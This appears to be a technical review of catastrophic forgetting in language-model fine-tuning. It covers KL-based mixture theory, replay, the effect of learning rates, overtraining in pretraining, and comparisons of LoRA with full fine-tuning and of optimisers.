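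In the simplest case, the model already represents both behaviours perfectly, and training adjusts only β. Suppose also that the two never produce the same output. If the training data contain only new behaviour, the model gives each example 1 − β times the probability that the new behaviour alone would give it. The forward KL from the data to the model is therefore

KL(new‖model) = log 1/(1 − β)

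This is 0.69 when β is 0.5, 0.11 when β is 0.1, and zero when β is zero, so the optimum is β = 0 even though the model had a perfect copy of the old behaviour. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan call this mass forgetting. They distinguish it from drift, in which the model still produces the old behaviour but in a distorted form.

The optimal β is still zero if the two behaviours overlap but are not identical, though overlap weakens the push towards zero. If the old and new behaviours are equally likely to produce "Please restart the router", a training example with that reply doesn't change β.

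Replay changes the optimum. Let λ be the share of training examples that come from the old behaviour. Apart from a constant, the loss is now

−λ log β − (1 − λ) log(1 − β)

The slope of the loss is zero when λ/β = (1 − λ)/(1 − β), which means β = λ. With 5% replay, the optimum keeps 5% of the probability on the old behaviour, even if the model started with 50%. Complete forgetting would now give an infinite loss, because the replayed examples would have a probability of zero.

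The old examples have to be in the training data. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan also consider training only on new data while mixing old behaviour into the model's outputs. This guarantees a minimum share of old behaviour, but the optimal value of the trainable β is still zero.

### Reverse KL and its target

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan contrast this with the reverse KL from the model to a target, KL(model‖target), which they use to represent reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Their target contains a share α of the old behaviour, and the optimum is β = α. Training also puts little pressure on an old behaviour that is already correct. For two bell curves of equal width, the upper bound on this pressure contains the factor exp(−δ²/8), where δ is the distance between their centres in standard deviations. This factor is 0.14 at δ = 4 and 0.0003 at δ = 8.

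The optima differ because the reverse-KL target is assumed to contain old behaviour, while the SFT data contain none. The direction of the KL divergence does not cause the difference. If the SFT data include the same share α of old behaviour, the replay result gives the same optimum, β = α. If the reverse-KL target contains only new behaviour, its optimum is β = 0, as it is for SFT on new behaviour alone.

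Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has a target that keeps some of the starting model's behaviour. Chen and colleagues give the standard result that this target, the ideal distribution, is the starting model's distribution with each output's probability multiplied by exp(reward/τ), where τ is the strength of the penalty, and then rescaled. Outputs with equal rewards therefore keep their relative probabilities. If "router" was seven times as likely as "gateway" and both earn the same reward, it is still seven times as likely in the target.

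However, an old behaviour that earns less reward can almost disappear. Suppose new outputs earn a reward of 1 and old ones earn 0, and τ is 0.05, the value Chen and colleagues used when they tested such a penalty. The probability of the new outputs relative to the old ones then grows by a factor of e²⁰, or about 485 million. In practice, the theorem's condition therefore holds only if the old behaviour also earns a good reward or the penalty is much stronger.

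In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, forgetting also depended on the structure of the model. They trained models made of bell curves until the overlap with the new behaviour had risen by 0.9. When the model was a single curve, its overlap with the old behaviour fell by 0.64 under forward KL and 0.70 under reverse KL. When it had a second curve available for the new behaviour, the overlap fell by 0.12 under forward KL and hardly at all under reverse KL. The drop under forward KL was small, even though its optimum keeps none of the old behaviour, because training stopped at the 0.9 rise, before the model reached that optimum.

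### Stopping before the optimum

Real fine-tuning also stops early, so the speed of the collapse matters. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan give an equation for how β changes when gradient descent adjusts its log-odds, log(β/(1 − β)). If the behaviours don't overlap, the gradient with respect to the log-odds has size β, so it shrinks as the old behaviour disappears.

AdamW largely cancels the size of the gradient, so the log-odds would instead fall by roughly the learning rate at every step. The table shows the number of steps times the learning rate that each method needs to reduce β from 0.5, ignoring weight decay.

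| Share of old behaviour left | Gradient descent | AdamW (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 2.2 |
| 0.01 | 103 | 4.6 |
| 0.001 | 1,005 | 6.9 |

Neither method ever reaches zero, but AdamW comes close much sooner. Whether a real run gets that close depends on its length and learning rate.

*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* describes a similar collapse in small transformers, the type of network used for language models. The researchers pretrained them on an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of its rules. Although the training did not explicitly penalize using the other rules, the share of the models' choices that followed them fell from about half to almost zero. In a model pretrained on English and French, fine-tuning on English alone nearly eliminated French output in fewer than 100 steps.

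The models' internal representations of the missing rules lasted far longer, which looks more like mass forgetting than drift. The number of steps before the outputs changed was inversely proportional to the learning rate, while the number before the representations changed was inversely proportional to its square. Cutting the learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.00003 therefore delayed the change in outputs by a factor of about 3 and the change in representations by a factor of about 11.

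The researchers attribute the slower change to noise. A weight's distance from its starting value grows in proportion to the number of steps when successive updates push it in the same direction, but only with the square root of that number when the direction varies randomly. A penalty on distance from the starting weights protected the representations but did not prevent the rapid change in outputs, apparently because a small move in the weights was enough to suppress the old behaviour.

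### Prompts outside the training data

The mixture theorem concerns a single distribution of outputs, but a language model has a different distribution for each prompt. On help-desk prompts, the router company may want a β of zero, so that its house style fully replaces the model's generic answers. Since the loss has no term for French or Python prompts, the theorem does not imply that β falls on those. Any forgetting there must come from changes to the weights that all prompts share.

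We can roughly estimate the size of this effect from the overlap between prompts. Suppose training reduces β on help-desk prompts from 0.5 to 0.001, which lowers its log-odds by 6.9. Suppose also that the model's old, correct behaviour on a Python prompt starts with a probability of 0.99. If the overlap is one tenth, the log-odds there fall by 0.69 and the probability drops to 0.98. If the overlap is one half, the probability drops to 0.76. The mixture theorem gives the same optimum in both cases, so we can't use it to tell mild forgetting from serious damage.

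*Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) studies models that handle images as well as text. It argues that this interference is the main cause of forgetting because the other factors in Ren and Sutherland's formula have upper limits. That reason doesn't fully support the conclusion, because a factor with an upper limit can still vary a great deal below it. For instance, the difference between prediction and target shrinks towards zero as the model learns.

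The mixture model gives each behaviour its own parameters, so its result that a correct old behaviour hardly drifts is also less reliable when behaviours share weights. The curvature formula allows for shared weights, but only as an approximation near the starting weights.

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that exact formulas for forgetting exist mainly for linear models and closely related ones that use squared error. In those models, if fine-tuning makes the smallest change that fits the new data, it preserves any part of the old solution that the new data do not constrain. Full fine-tuning with AdamW doesn't meet these conditions, so researchers have to measure how much a language model retains.

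## Experiments that vary the learning rate, the data and the pretraining

Fine-tuning a model with a single recipe can show that forgetting occurs, but not whether a different recipe would have prevented it. Later experiments therefore vary the learning rate, the training data or the length of pretraining. Some also compare models only after they have learned the new task about equally well.

### Five tasks with one recipe

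In *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models with 1.1 to 7.1 billion weights on five writing tasks in succession. The models learned to simplify text, reply to someone describing an emotional experience, write the question that a passage answers, explain how two sentences relate, and write headlines. After each task, they tested the models' reasoning, reading comprehension and general knowledge. They tested knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many subjects with four options per question.

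They report forgetting as the average percentage fall in a score over the five stages. The last column of the table is calculated from the same scores but counts only the part of the starting score above 25%, because guessing earns about 25% on MMLU.

| Model | MMLU before, % | MMLU after five tasks, % | Reported forgetting, % | Share of above-chance score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ-1.1B | 27.2 | 23.8 | 9.5 | all |
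| BLOOMZ-1.7B | 28.7 | 24.5 | 10.7 | all |
| BLOOMZ-3B | 30.0 | 24.3 | 14.6 | all |
| BLOOMZ-7.1B | 33.1 | 25.6 | 18.4 | 92% |
| LLaMA-7B | 37.3 | 24.1 | 34.6 | all |
| Alpaca-7B | 39.3 | 29.9 | 18.1 | 66% |

Reported forgetting nearly doubles from the smallest BLOOMZ model to the largest, and Luo and colleagues conclude that larger models forget more in this range. But the paper acknowledges that all four BLOOMZ models ended up close to guessing. The largest lost the most because it started with the highest scores, and when forgetting is measured relative to chance, size made almost no difference.

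Another model, mT0-3.7B, fell from 31.0% to 20.1%, well below the roughly 25% expected from guessing. Lost knowledge alone would not push the score below chance, so fine-tuning probably also changed how the model answers multiple-choice questions.

Alpaca, a version of LLaMA instruction-tuned on 52,000 examples, retained much more than LLaMA did. Luo and colleagues infer that general instruction tuning protects a model against later forgetting. But they used the same prompt template as Alpaca's developers, so Alpaca may just have had less to learn. BLOOM-7.1B finished at 24.8% and its instruction-tuned version, BLOOMZ-7.1B, at 25.6%, which is no evidence of protection.

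Luo and colleagues trained every model for three epochs per task at a learning rate of 0.00002. They didn't test a lower rate, and some of the tasks may not have needed such a high one. BLOOMZ-7.1B's score for simplifying text rose only from 45.3 to 47.2. Using one rate for all sizes also makes the sizes harder to compare. With Adam, each weight moves by roughly the learning rate at each step, and each output of a wider layer sums more of these changes. The same rate can therefore change a larger model's behaviour more.

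### Lower learning rates

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*, point out that most papers reporting severe forgetting used learning rates of 0.000005 or 0.00002. They fine-tuned three models with 3 to 4 billion weights at lower rates. One of their datasets was MedCalc, where the model calculates a clinical quantity, such as a stroke risk score, from a patient's note. Its 10,100 training examples include worked reasoning.

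In each run, they kept the checkpoint with the best MedCalc score and then tested its general capabilities. The general score below is the average score on three tests: IFEval for following instructions, GSM8K for school mathematics and HumanEval for writing Python. All scores are percentages.

| Model | MedCalc, rate 0.000001 | MedCalc, rate 0.000005 | General, rate 0.000001 | General, rate 0.000005 |
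|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.5 | 54.6 | 62.0 | 33.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.8 | 57.8 | 78.4 | 54.3 |
| Gemma3-4B | 55.9 | 55.1 | 67.3 | 26.6 |
| Average | 53.4 | 55.8 | 69.2 | 38.1 |

On average, models trained at the lower rate scored 2.4 points lower on MedCalc and 31 points higher on general capability than those trained at the higher rate. MedCalc has about 1,050 test questions, so a gap of up to about 4 points could come from the choice of questions, but Qwen2.5-3B's 5-point gap is probably real. Even so, much of the forgetting at the higher rate was avoidable, as it was when Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to choose software tools.

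Lin and colleagues also derive an upper bound on forgetting. If fine-tuning improves the loss on the new task by Δ in steps of relative size λ, then the loss on general text rises by at most

k₁Δ + k₂Δ²λ

where k₁ and k₂ are constants that depend on the model and the data. Smaller steps shrink the second term but leave the first one unchanged, so even infinitely small steps don't guarantee zero forgetting. The experiments fit this. In some cases the lowest rate still reduced general scores, and in others it left a noticeable gap on the new task. As an upper bound, though, the formula can't prove that larger steps do forget more.

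The kind of target output affects which learning rates are safe. Lin and colleagues also used ESCI, a shopping dataset in which the model decides whether a product is an exact match for a search, a substitute, a complement or irrelevant. Lower rates gave a clearly better trade-off when the targets contained reasoning, but a rate of 0.000005 did about as well as 0.000001 when they contained only the label.

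They explain this by counting the tokens to which the model assigns low probability. In their analysis, the largest safe step is proportional to 1/√s, where s is the average number of such tokens per example. If worked answers average 16 of these tokens and bare labels average one, training on the labels allows steps four times as large.

This count may also explain why a low learning rate was enough for MedCalc. The models got most of the final answers wrong, but they already gave most tokens in the worked answers a probability close to 1, so training needed to raise the probability of only a small share of the tokens. New facts are harder to learn because the model initially gives an invented name or birthplace a very low probability.

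*Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (Prashant, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this harder case with TOFU, a dataset of questions and answers about 200 fictional authors. Standard SFT raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on held-out questions about the authors from 53.5% to 83.5%, but lowered its average on four general tests by 9.6 points. With a small learning rate, the general average fell by only 1.5 points, but accuracy on the held-out questions reached just 65.8%. The small rate thus prevented 84% of the forgetting, but also 59% of the learning. In Llama-3-8B, it prevented 84% of the forgetting and 45% of the learning.

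Low-rate runs may simply have needed more updates. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained small models at many rates until they all reached the same loss on the new data. Once the rate was low enough, halving it doubled the number of updates needed. In that range, lowering the rate did not reduce forgetting further, as one would expect if Lin and colleagues' first term sets a floor.

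For the router company, this means that a low learning rate requires more training but is not necessarily less effective. Comparing the two rates after the same number of epochs will favour the higher one on the new task. The evidence still lacks a low-rate run on TOFU that continues until it reaches 83.5%.

### The same loss with different amounts of damage

In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) compared learning rates at equal training loss. They fine-tuned four models with about a billion weights each (OLMo 1, OLMo 2, Hubble and Gemma 3) on Anthropic-HH, a collection of conversations with an assistant. Every run used a constant rate after a short warm-up and continued until the model stopped improving on held-out conversations or reached 30,000 updates. Throughout each run, they tracked the model's average score on six multiple-choice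 tests of science and common sense.

In all four models, runs with higher learning rates had lower general scores at the same training loss on the conversations. Training loss alone is therefore not enough to determine how much a model has forgotten.

Rofin and colleagues then looked for a difference inside the models. At each layer, a model represents each token as a list of numbers, which is a point in a space with many dimensions. They found the directions in which these points vary most, before and after fine-tuning, and measured the average angle between the two sets of directions. An angle of zero means that the main directions haven't changed. At equal training loss, higher learning rates produced larger angles. In Gemma 3, a separate measure based on a layer's individual features gave almost the same pattern.

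To see why, they measured the loss and the angle at several points between the old and new weights for each of the first 100 updates of a run. The angle grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved. The loss fell quickly at first and then more slowly, because an update follows the slope at its starting point and the slope flattens along the way. The last part of a long step therefore rotates the representations about as much as the first part but lowers the loss less.

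Suppose a step of length s lowers the loss by s − s²/2 and rotates the representations by s degrees. A step of length 1 then lowers the loss by 0.5 and rotates the representations by 1 degree, while a step of length 0.1 lowers it by 0.095 and rotates them by 0.1 degrees. If each new step starts from a similar slope, ten short steps lower the loss by 0.95 and rotate the representations by 1 degree in total. Lowering the loss by the same amount with long steps would rotate them by 1.9 degrees.

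This calculation assumes that the rotations add up. If the weights bounce back and forth across a valley in the loss, some of the rotation cancels out and the added disadvantage of long steps is smaller. The angles measured at equal loss don't depend on this assumption, and they were consistently larger at higher learning rates.

Rofin and colleagues reproduced the effect in a simple regression model in which each coefficient is the product of two trainable numbers. They started it from "pretrained" coefficients, some of which were irrelevant to the new data. There were more coefficients than training examples, so many solutions fitted the data perfectly. The model reached a solution that kept the irrelevant coefficients when trained with small steps, and one that had mostly lost them when trained with large steps.

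In the language models, much of the rotation happened in the first few updates. Prashant and colleagues offer a possible reason. They prove that, under certain smoothness assumptions, one small step of gradient descent raises the loss on old tasks by at most roughly a constant times

η × √(loss on the current batch)

If the loss falls from 4 to 0.25 during training, this limit is four times higher at the start than at the end. However, the proof is for plain gradient descent and may not carry over to AdamW, whose updates depend little on the size of the gradient.

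Part of the early drop in Rofin and colleagues' scores may also come from how they tested the models, because they put the questions into a chat format for the fine-tuned models but not for the original ones. This could lower the scores of all fine-tuned models relative to the original, but it wouldn't explain the differences between learning rates.

Matching training loss helps isolate the effect of the learning rate, but the router company would care more about how well the model replies to new customers. A model can reach a low training loss partly by memorising transcripts. Rofin and colleagues therefore say that their results can't show how to balance forgetting against performance on the new task.

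### Longer pretraining

The starting model affects forgetting too. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OLMo-1B checkpoints saved at different points in pretraining. For each checkpoint, they tried seven learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.0002 and chose the one that gave the best result on the new task. They averaged results over three runs.

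Before fine-tuning, the checkpoints kept improving as pretraining went on. After fine-tuning on Anthropic-HH, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did worse than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. It scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval, in which another language model compares responses to instructions, and about 2% lower on ARC, a set of science questions. On the general tests, it dropped to the level of a checkpoint pretrained on half as many tokens. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining.

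The effect depended on the task and the model. When OLMo-1B was trained to answer questions about images, longer pretraining continued to help on the new task but increased the losses on several text tests. Catastrophic overtraining was not observed in a model with 7 billion weights pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

These checkpoints differ in learning rate as well as in the amount of text, because they come from a single run in which the rate gradually fell. To remove this difference, Springer and colleagues pretrained their own models with 15, 30 and 90 million weights on 4 to 128 billion tokens, and let the learning rate decay to zero in every run.

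They first added random noise to the weights of these models. For a given amount of noise, the damage to predictions on web text grew steadily with the length of pretraining. Beyond a certain length, the damage grew faster than the underlying model improved, so more pretraining made the noisy model worse.

Fine-tuning had a similar effect. At a fixed learning rate, the weights moved about the same distance however long pretraining had lasted, but the damage was greater in models with more pretraining. The extra forgetting therefore comes from greater sensitivity to changes in the weights, not from larger changes.

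Choosing the best learning rate for each model helped in some cases. With the 30-million-weight model, longer pretraining eventually worsened predictions on web text after fine-tuning on mathematics, code and two of the classification tasks. For two classification tasks, it also worsened performance on the task itself. A lower learning rate would have reduced the damage to general predictions but made performance on the new task somewhat worse.

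Springer and colleagues explain the noise result mathematically for a small two-layer linear network, which learns strong patterns first and weak ones later. Learning a pattern of strength σ lowers the loss by σ². Noise in the weights then adds at least 2dγ²σ to the loss, where d is the width of the network and γ is the size of the noise.

Suppose 2dγ² is 0.5. Learning a pattern of strength 2 lowers the loss by 4, and noise raises it by about 1. Learning a pattern of strength 0.2 lowers the loss by only 0.04, and noise raises it by at least 0.1, so learning that pattern raises the loss overall. In this model, longer pretraining eventually adds only patterns so weak that noise adds more loss than they remove.

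### Sharpness or exhausted capacity

Rofin and colleagues attribute overtraining in language models to the falling learning rate in pretraining, which they argue leaves the model at a sharper point of the loss. Sharpness is the largest curvature of the loss in any direction. If the curvature in one direction is h, a gradient descent step with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the minimum in that direction by 1 − ηh. When h exceeds 2/η, this factor is below −1 and each step overshoots by more than the one before, so training can settle only where the sharpness is below about 2/η. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth raises this limit tenfold.

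In simple networks, sharpness tends to rise until it reaches the limit and then stay near it. Nobody has proved that the same happens in language models, which are trained with AdamW and random batches. Measuring a large model's sharpness directly is impractical, so Rofin and colleagues added a tiny amount of noise to the weights and measured how much the predictions changed. In a model with 14 million weights, this estimate closely followed the true sharpness.

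The researchers' estimates of sharpness increased during the pretraining of all five models they examined. Two of these models, Apertus 8B and SmolLM3 3B, were pretrained with a learning rate that stayed constant for most of the run and was lowered only at the end. In both, sharpness stayed flat while the rate was constant and rose steeply once it fell. The researchers then fine-tuned checkpoints from SmolLM3's pretraining, all in the same way, for 500 updates each. Forgetting and the rotation of the representations both jumped at the point in pretraining where sharpness began to rise steeply.

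However, a direct test did not confirm the link between a falling learning rate and sharpness. Rofin and colleagues continued SmolLM3's pretraining for 2,000 updates, once at a constant rate and once with the rate falling to zero over the second half. Sharpness was similar in the two runs throughout, and even declined slightly. They suspect that the run was too short or that a change of pretraining data affected the result. Both explanations are reasonable, but so far the only evidence for the link is that the changes in learning rate and sharpness coincide.

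Greater sharpness may also explain only part of the sensitivity. When Springer and colleagues changed the weights substantially, the loss rose much more than the quadratic formula predicted. In the models Watts and colleagues fine-tuned, however, it usually rose less than the formula predicted. Both groups used models with fewer than 100 million weights, so even at that size, curvature at the starting point doesn't seem to reliably predict the effect of large weight changes.

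Another explanation, from Marek and colleagues, is that small models run out of storage capacity. They cite estimates that a language model can store 2 to 4 bits per weight, so a model with 6 million weights could hold 1.5 to 3 megabytes. If pretraining has already used most of this space, the model can learn new information only by overwriting what it has already stored.

They pretrained one model of this size on about 20 tokens per weight and another on about 17,000, then fine-tuned both on Spanish text. During fine-tuning, they used a form of replay that penalised changes in the model's predictions on text it had generated before fine-tuning. The model with little pretraining improved at Spanish without getting worse at English, but the heavily pretrained one could improve in one language only by getting worse in the other.

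Marek and colleagues also trained small models from scratch on different mixtures of English and Spanish until the models stopped improving. No mixture produced a model that was good at both. This is stronger evidence for a capacity limit than the fine-tuning results, because these models had no earlier training to damage.

A capacity limit can't explain most ordinary forgetting, though. The lightly pretrained model had plenty of spare capacity, and small models like it still forget when nothing in the training objective protects their old abilities. Limited capacity sets a minimum amount of forgetting for a given amount of learning, and the learning rate and the data determine how far a run exceeds that minimum.

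Other experiments by Marek and colleagues suggest that the learning rate in pretraining also affects forgetting. They pretrained 6-million-weight models at different learning rates until all had the same loss on English, then fine-tuned them until all had the same loss on Spanish. Models pretrained at higher rates forgot less. Since the models were the same size and predicted English equally well, the difference is hard to attribute to how much of their capacity was in use. The paper also cites a study by Yano and colleagues in which pretraining without learning-rate decay improved the results of later fine-tuning.

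Researchers could separate the explanations properly by pretraining a model at a constant learning rate for much longer and fine-tuning checkpoints along the way. Forgetting should increase as the model uses up its capacity if capacity is the main cause, and stay level if the falling learning rate is. In SmolLM3, the rotation caused by fine-tuning stayed level until the learning rate fell, which favours the second explanation for that model, although a model of its size may not have used up its capacity by then.

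The reverse experiment would train models on the same amount of text and lower the learning rate for only some of them. But lowering the rate usually improves a model's predictions too, so the models would differ in how much they had learned as well as in sharpness, unless researchers also matched them on pretraining loss, as Marek and colleagues did.

Springer and colleagues' small models leave the matter unsettled. The learning rate fell to zero in all of them, but the longest run was 32 times as long as the shortest, so it also spent about 32 times as many updates at low rates. It had more time to become sharp and more text to fill its capacity. The absence of overtraining in the 7-billion-weight model is equally ambiguous, because at 3 trillion tokens it had been trained on about 430 tokens per weight, compared with about 3,000 for OLMo-1B. The answer matters in practice because, according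 to Marek and colleagues, developers have trained some small models on as many as 60,000 tokens per weight.

### The length and content of fine-tuning

Developers often ask how many epochs are safe, but these experiments don't isolate the effect of epochs. Adding an epoch both increases the number of updates and repeats the same examples. A test that separates these effects would compare training on fresh data with training on repeated data, using the same number of updates and the same learning rate.

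How forgetting progresses during training seems to depend on the data. On Anthropic-HH, Rofin and colleagues' models generally lost more ability as the training loss fell. On Tülu 3, a broader collection of instructions, the models forgot quickly at the start and then changed little. Stopping early would therefore help preserve ability on Anthropic-HH but make almost no difference on Tülu 3.

The damage can also vary widely by subject. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) reports the results of fine-tuning Llama3-8B-Instruct on LIMO, a small set of mathematics problems with long worked solutions. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, performance fell by 12.0% in engineering and 5.7% in physics, but by only 0.9% in mathematics, 0.3% in history and 0.1% in business.

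Performance fell most in the subjects closest to mathematics. A training example has the greatest influence on prompts that the model represents similarly, and this influence can be harmful as well as helpful. Some of the loss could also come from changes in how the model writes out its calculations. A benchmark with few engineering questions would have missed most of the loss.

Most of the experiments use only a few general tests. Lin and colleagues average scores from three, and Rofin and colleagues use six multiple-choice tests that don't require the model to write anything. Testing old and new abilities separately can also understate the practical harm when one request needs both. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives an example in which SFT raised mathematical correctness from 40.6% to 65.0%, but the model no longer followed instructions about answer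 format. A user who needs a particular format may be worse off despite the better mathematics.

The same paper reports that SFT lowered general scores by an average of 33.2 percentage points, close to the 31-point gap between Lin and colleagues' results at two learning rates. A drop that large could come from a poor choice of learning rate as easily as from a real limit of SFT, so it is hard to interpret without results at other rates.

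### Do larger models forget more?

Luo and colleagues concluded that larger models forget more, while Marek and colleagues found that they forget less, but the two experiments measured different things. Luo and colleagues trained all their models with the same recipe and measured forgetting as the percentage drop from each model's initial score, which was higher for larger models. Marek and colleagues compared models of different sizes that had reached the same pretraining loss, and trained each one until it had learned the new data equally well.

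The later design is better for studying the effect of size, because a model doesn't score worse just for starting with more knowledge to lose. But the comparison is slightly artificial. A large model has to stop pretraining early to match a small model's pretraining loss, which leaves it with unusually large spare capacity. Among released models, one with 7 billion weights would normally have a lower pretraining loss than one with 1 billion. Its extra capacity may be partly full, and it may have more knowledge that fine-tuning can damage.

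The range of sizes is also narrow. Marek and colleagues compare sizes only up to 46 million weights, and the fine-tuned models discussed here have at most about 8 billion. Lin and colleagues say they lacked the computing power to test larger models or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Luo and colleagues suggest that models with 70 billion weights or more might need smaller changes to learn a new task, which would reduce forgetting.

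To test this, researchers could take a family of models from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, tune the learning rate separately for each size, and train every model to the same score on the new task. They would also need general tests on which even the smallest model starts well above chance, so that every model's score has room to fall.

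## Full fine-tuning compared with changing fewer weights

A lower learning rate limits how far each weight moves. Developers can also train far fewer parameters, most often with LoRA. They usually choose LoRA to save memory, but it also has a reputation for causing less forgetting.

LoRA freezes a weight matrix W and replaces it in the model with

W + (α/r)BA

If W is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, B is 4,096 × r and A is r × 4,096, where r is called the rank. The scaling factor α is fixed. B starts at zero, so the model is unchanged at first. Full fine-tuning trains all 16,777,216 entries of W. At rank 16, LoRA trains 2 × 4,096 × 16, or 131,072 numbers, which is 0.8% as many. At rank 256, it trains 12.5% as many.

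LoRA still generally changes all 16.8 million effective weights, because the product BA has a nonzero entry in every position. It restricts the pattern of these changes. For each input, A computes r weighted sums, and the layer's output changes only through those sums. A rank-16 update therefore has no effect on inputs in 4,080 of the 4,096 independent directions. If the inputs from pretraining text lie mostly in those directions, forgetting should be small, but LoRA doesn't guarantee that they do.

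### Learning less and forgetting less

LoRA's reputation comes largely from *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, by Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024). They trained Llama-2-7B on code and on mathematics, using either continued pretraining or instruction tuning. Continued pretraining used up to 20 billion tokens of Python code or mathematical web pages. Instruction tuning used question-answer pairs, about 73 million tokens for code and 103 million for mathematics, and ran for up to 16 epochs. They measured general ability as the average score on three tests of common sense and school science, where guessing would score about 0.33.

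After 16 epochs of instruction tuning on code, the general score was 0.414 with full fine-tuning and 0.509 with LoRA at rank 64. The gap was much smaller with training on mathematics, where full fine-tuning scored 0.559 and LoRA at rank 256 scored 0.567.

However, neither method needed 16 epochs, and the two had not learned equally well. Where possible, the table pairs runs from the same experiments with closer scores on the new task. These scores are from HumanEval for code and GSM8K for mathematics, and all LoRA runs use rank 256.

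| Training | Method and length | New task | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, instruction tuning | Full, 8 epochs | 0.497 | 0.446 |
| | LoRA, 4 epochs | 0.498 | 0.631 |
| Code, continued pretraining | Full, 4 billion tokens | 0.218 | 0.599 |
| | LoRA, 20 billion tokens | 0.224 | 0.617 |
| Mathematics, instruction tuning | Full, 2 epochs | 0.641 | 0.599 |
| | LoRA, 4 epochs | 0.625 | 0.599 |
| Mathematics, continued pretraining | Full, 20 billion tokens | 0.293 | 0.618 |
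| | LoRA, 20 billion tokens | 0.202 | 0.616 |

LoRA had a large advantage only in instruction tuning on code, where it kept 18.5 points more at the same HumanEval score. In continued pretraining on code, the advantage was 1.8 points, compared with 7.2 when both methods trained on 20 billion tokens. In continued pretraining on mathematics, full fine-tuning learned far more and forgot no more. Biderman and colleagues conclude that LoRA can offer the better trade-off for code and full fine-tuning for mathematics, a more cautious claim than their paper's title.

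LoRA sometimes learns as much as full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) compares the two methods on instruction and reasoning data, tuning the learning rate separately for each condition. High-rank LoRA lowered the loss about as fast as full fine-tuning, provided it covered the feed-forward layers, which hold most of the weights. Lower ranks fell behind once they ran out of capacity.

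The article estimates that a network can store about 2 bits per trained parameter and that memorising text takes at most about 1 bit per token. By this estimate, rank-256 LoRA on Llama-2-7B can store about 1.3 billion bits, far more than the instruction data require but far less than the 20 billion bits that continued pretraining could require. This fits the results in the table, but it doesn't explain why rank-16 LoRA scored only 0.358 on HumanEval after four epochs on the code instructions, when full fine-tuning scored 0.470. By the same estimate, rank 16 should have had just enough capacity for those instructions.

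Thinking Machines measured loss and reward but not forgetting. Its results make a fair comparison of forgetting possible, because they show how to get LoRA to learn as much as full fine-tuning. It also found that LoRA's best learning rate is about ten times higher than full fine-tuning's, though the two rates aren't directly comparable because LoRA's applies to A and B, not to W.

### The same comparison over many learning rates

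Biderman and colleagues chose the learning rate that gave each method its best new-task score. For full fine-tuning, this choice can cause a lot of avoidable forgetting, so in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, Liu and colleagues compared the best trade-offs between new-task score and forgetting that each method could reach. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the same mathematics data for one epoch, using four learning rates for each method and LoRA ranks of 16, 64 and 256, and tested checkpoints during training. They also ran a smaller version of the experiment on a model with 123 million weights.

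When full fine-tuning used the same optimiser as pretraining (AdamW for Llama-2), they found that for every LoRA checkpoint there was a full fine-tuning checkpoint that forgot less and learned at least as much. In the smaller model, higher LoRA ranks generally gave a better trade-off between learning and forgetting, whereas one would expect the opposite if training fewer weights protected against forgetting.

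Liu and colleagues also reproduced the 2024 result from their own runs. When they compared the methods at the learning rates that gave each its best mathematics score, LoRA learned less and forgot less than full fine-tuning. When they chose lower rates, full fine-tuning learned more and forgot less than LoRA. In the first comparison, LoRA at rank 64 forgot more than LoRA at rank 256, although it trained a quarter as many weights. Training at rank 256 had failed at the highest learning rate, so that run used a lower one, and this difference outweighed the difference in the number of trained weights.

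Poor tuning of LoRA probably doesn't explain these results. The learning rates ran from 0.00005 to 0.0005 for LoRA and from 0.00001 to 0.0001 for full fine-tuning. LoRA's best learning rate is usually about ten times that of full fine-tuning, but its range here was only five times higher, so its rates were, if anything, relatively low.

But the Llama-2 experiment covers only mathematics, where Biderman and colleagues had found a slight advantage for full fine-tuning, while the large gap in their results was in code. In their two-epoch search, the best learning rate for full fine-tuning was 0.00005 on code and 0.00001 on mathematics, so a lower rate might well close much of the gap. Testing this would require running the same sweep on code with a model of this size.

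### Why the optimiser matters

Liu and colleagues tested the effect of the optimiser by pretraining two copies of the small model, one with AdamW and one with Muon, a newer optimiser that adjusts each weight matrix as a whole. They fine-tuned both models with each optimiser on mathematics, code and general instructions. Fine-tuning with the same optimiser used in pretraining always gave the better trade-off between learning and forgetting. Models fine-tuned using plain gradient descent with momentum learned the tasks reasonably well but forgot much more for the same amount of learning.

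To explain this, they estimate forgetting as ½E‖ΔWx‖², where ΔW is the change in a layer's weights and x is the layer's input on pretraining text. AdamW roughly limits how far any single weight can move in a step. If that limit is η, a step can change each of the layer's outputs by at most η times the sum of the absolute values of the inputs.

Suppose a layer has 4,096 inputs and the input vector has length 1. The inputs sum to 1 if one of them is 1 and the rest are zero, but they sum to 64 if they are all equal, at 1/64 each. The same AdamW step could therefore change the output 64 times as much in the second case. Liu and colleagues found that models pretrained with AdamW have inputs closer to the first case, with a few large values and many small ones, while Muon produces more even inputs. AdamW's steps are therefore better suited to models pretrained with AdamW than to those pretrained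 with Muon.

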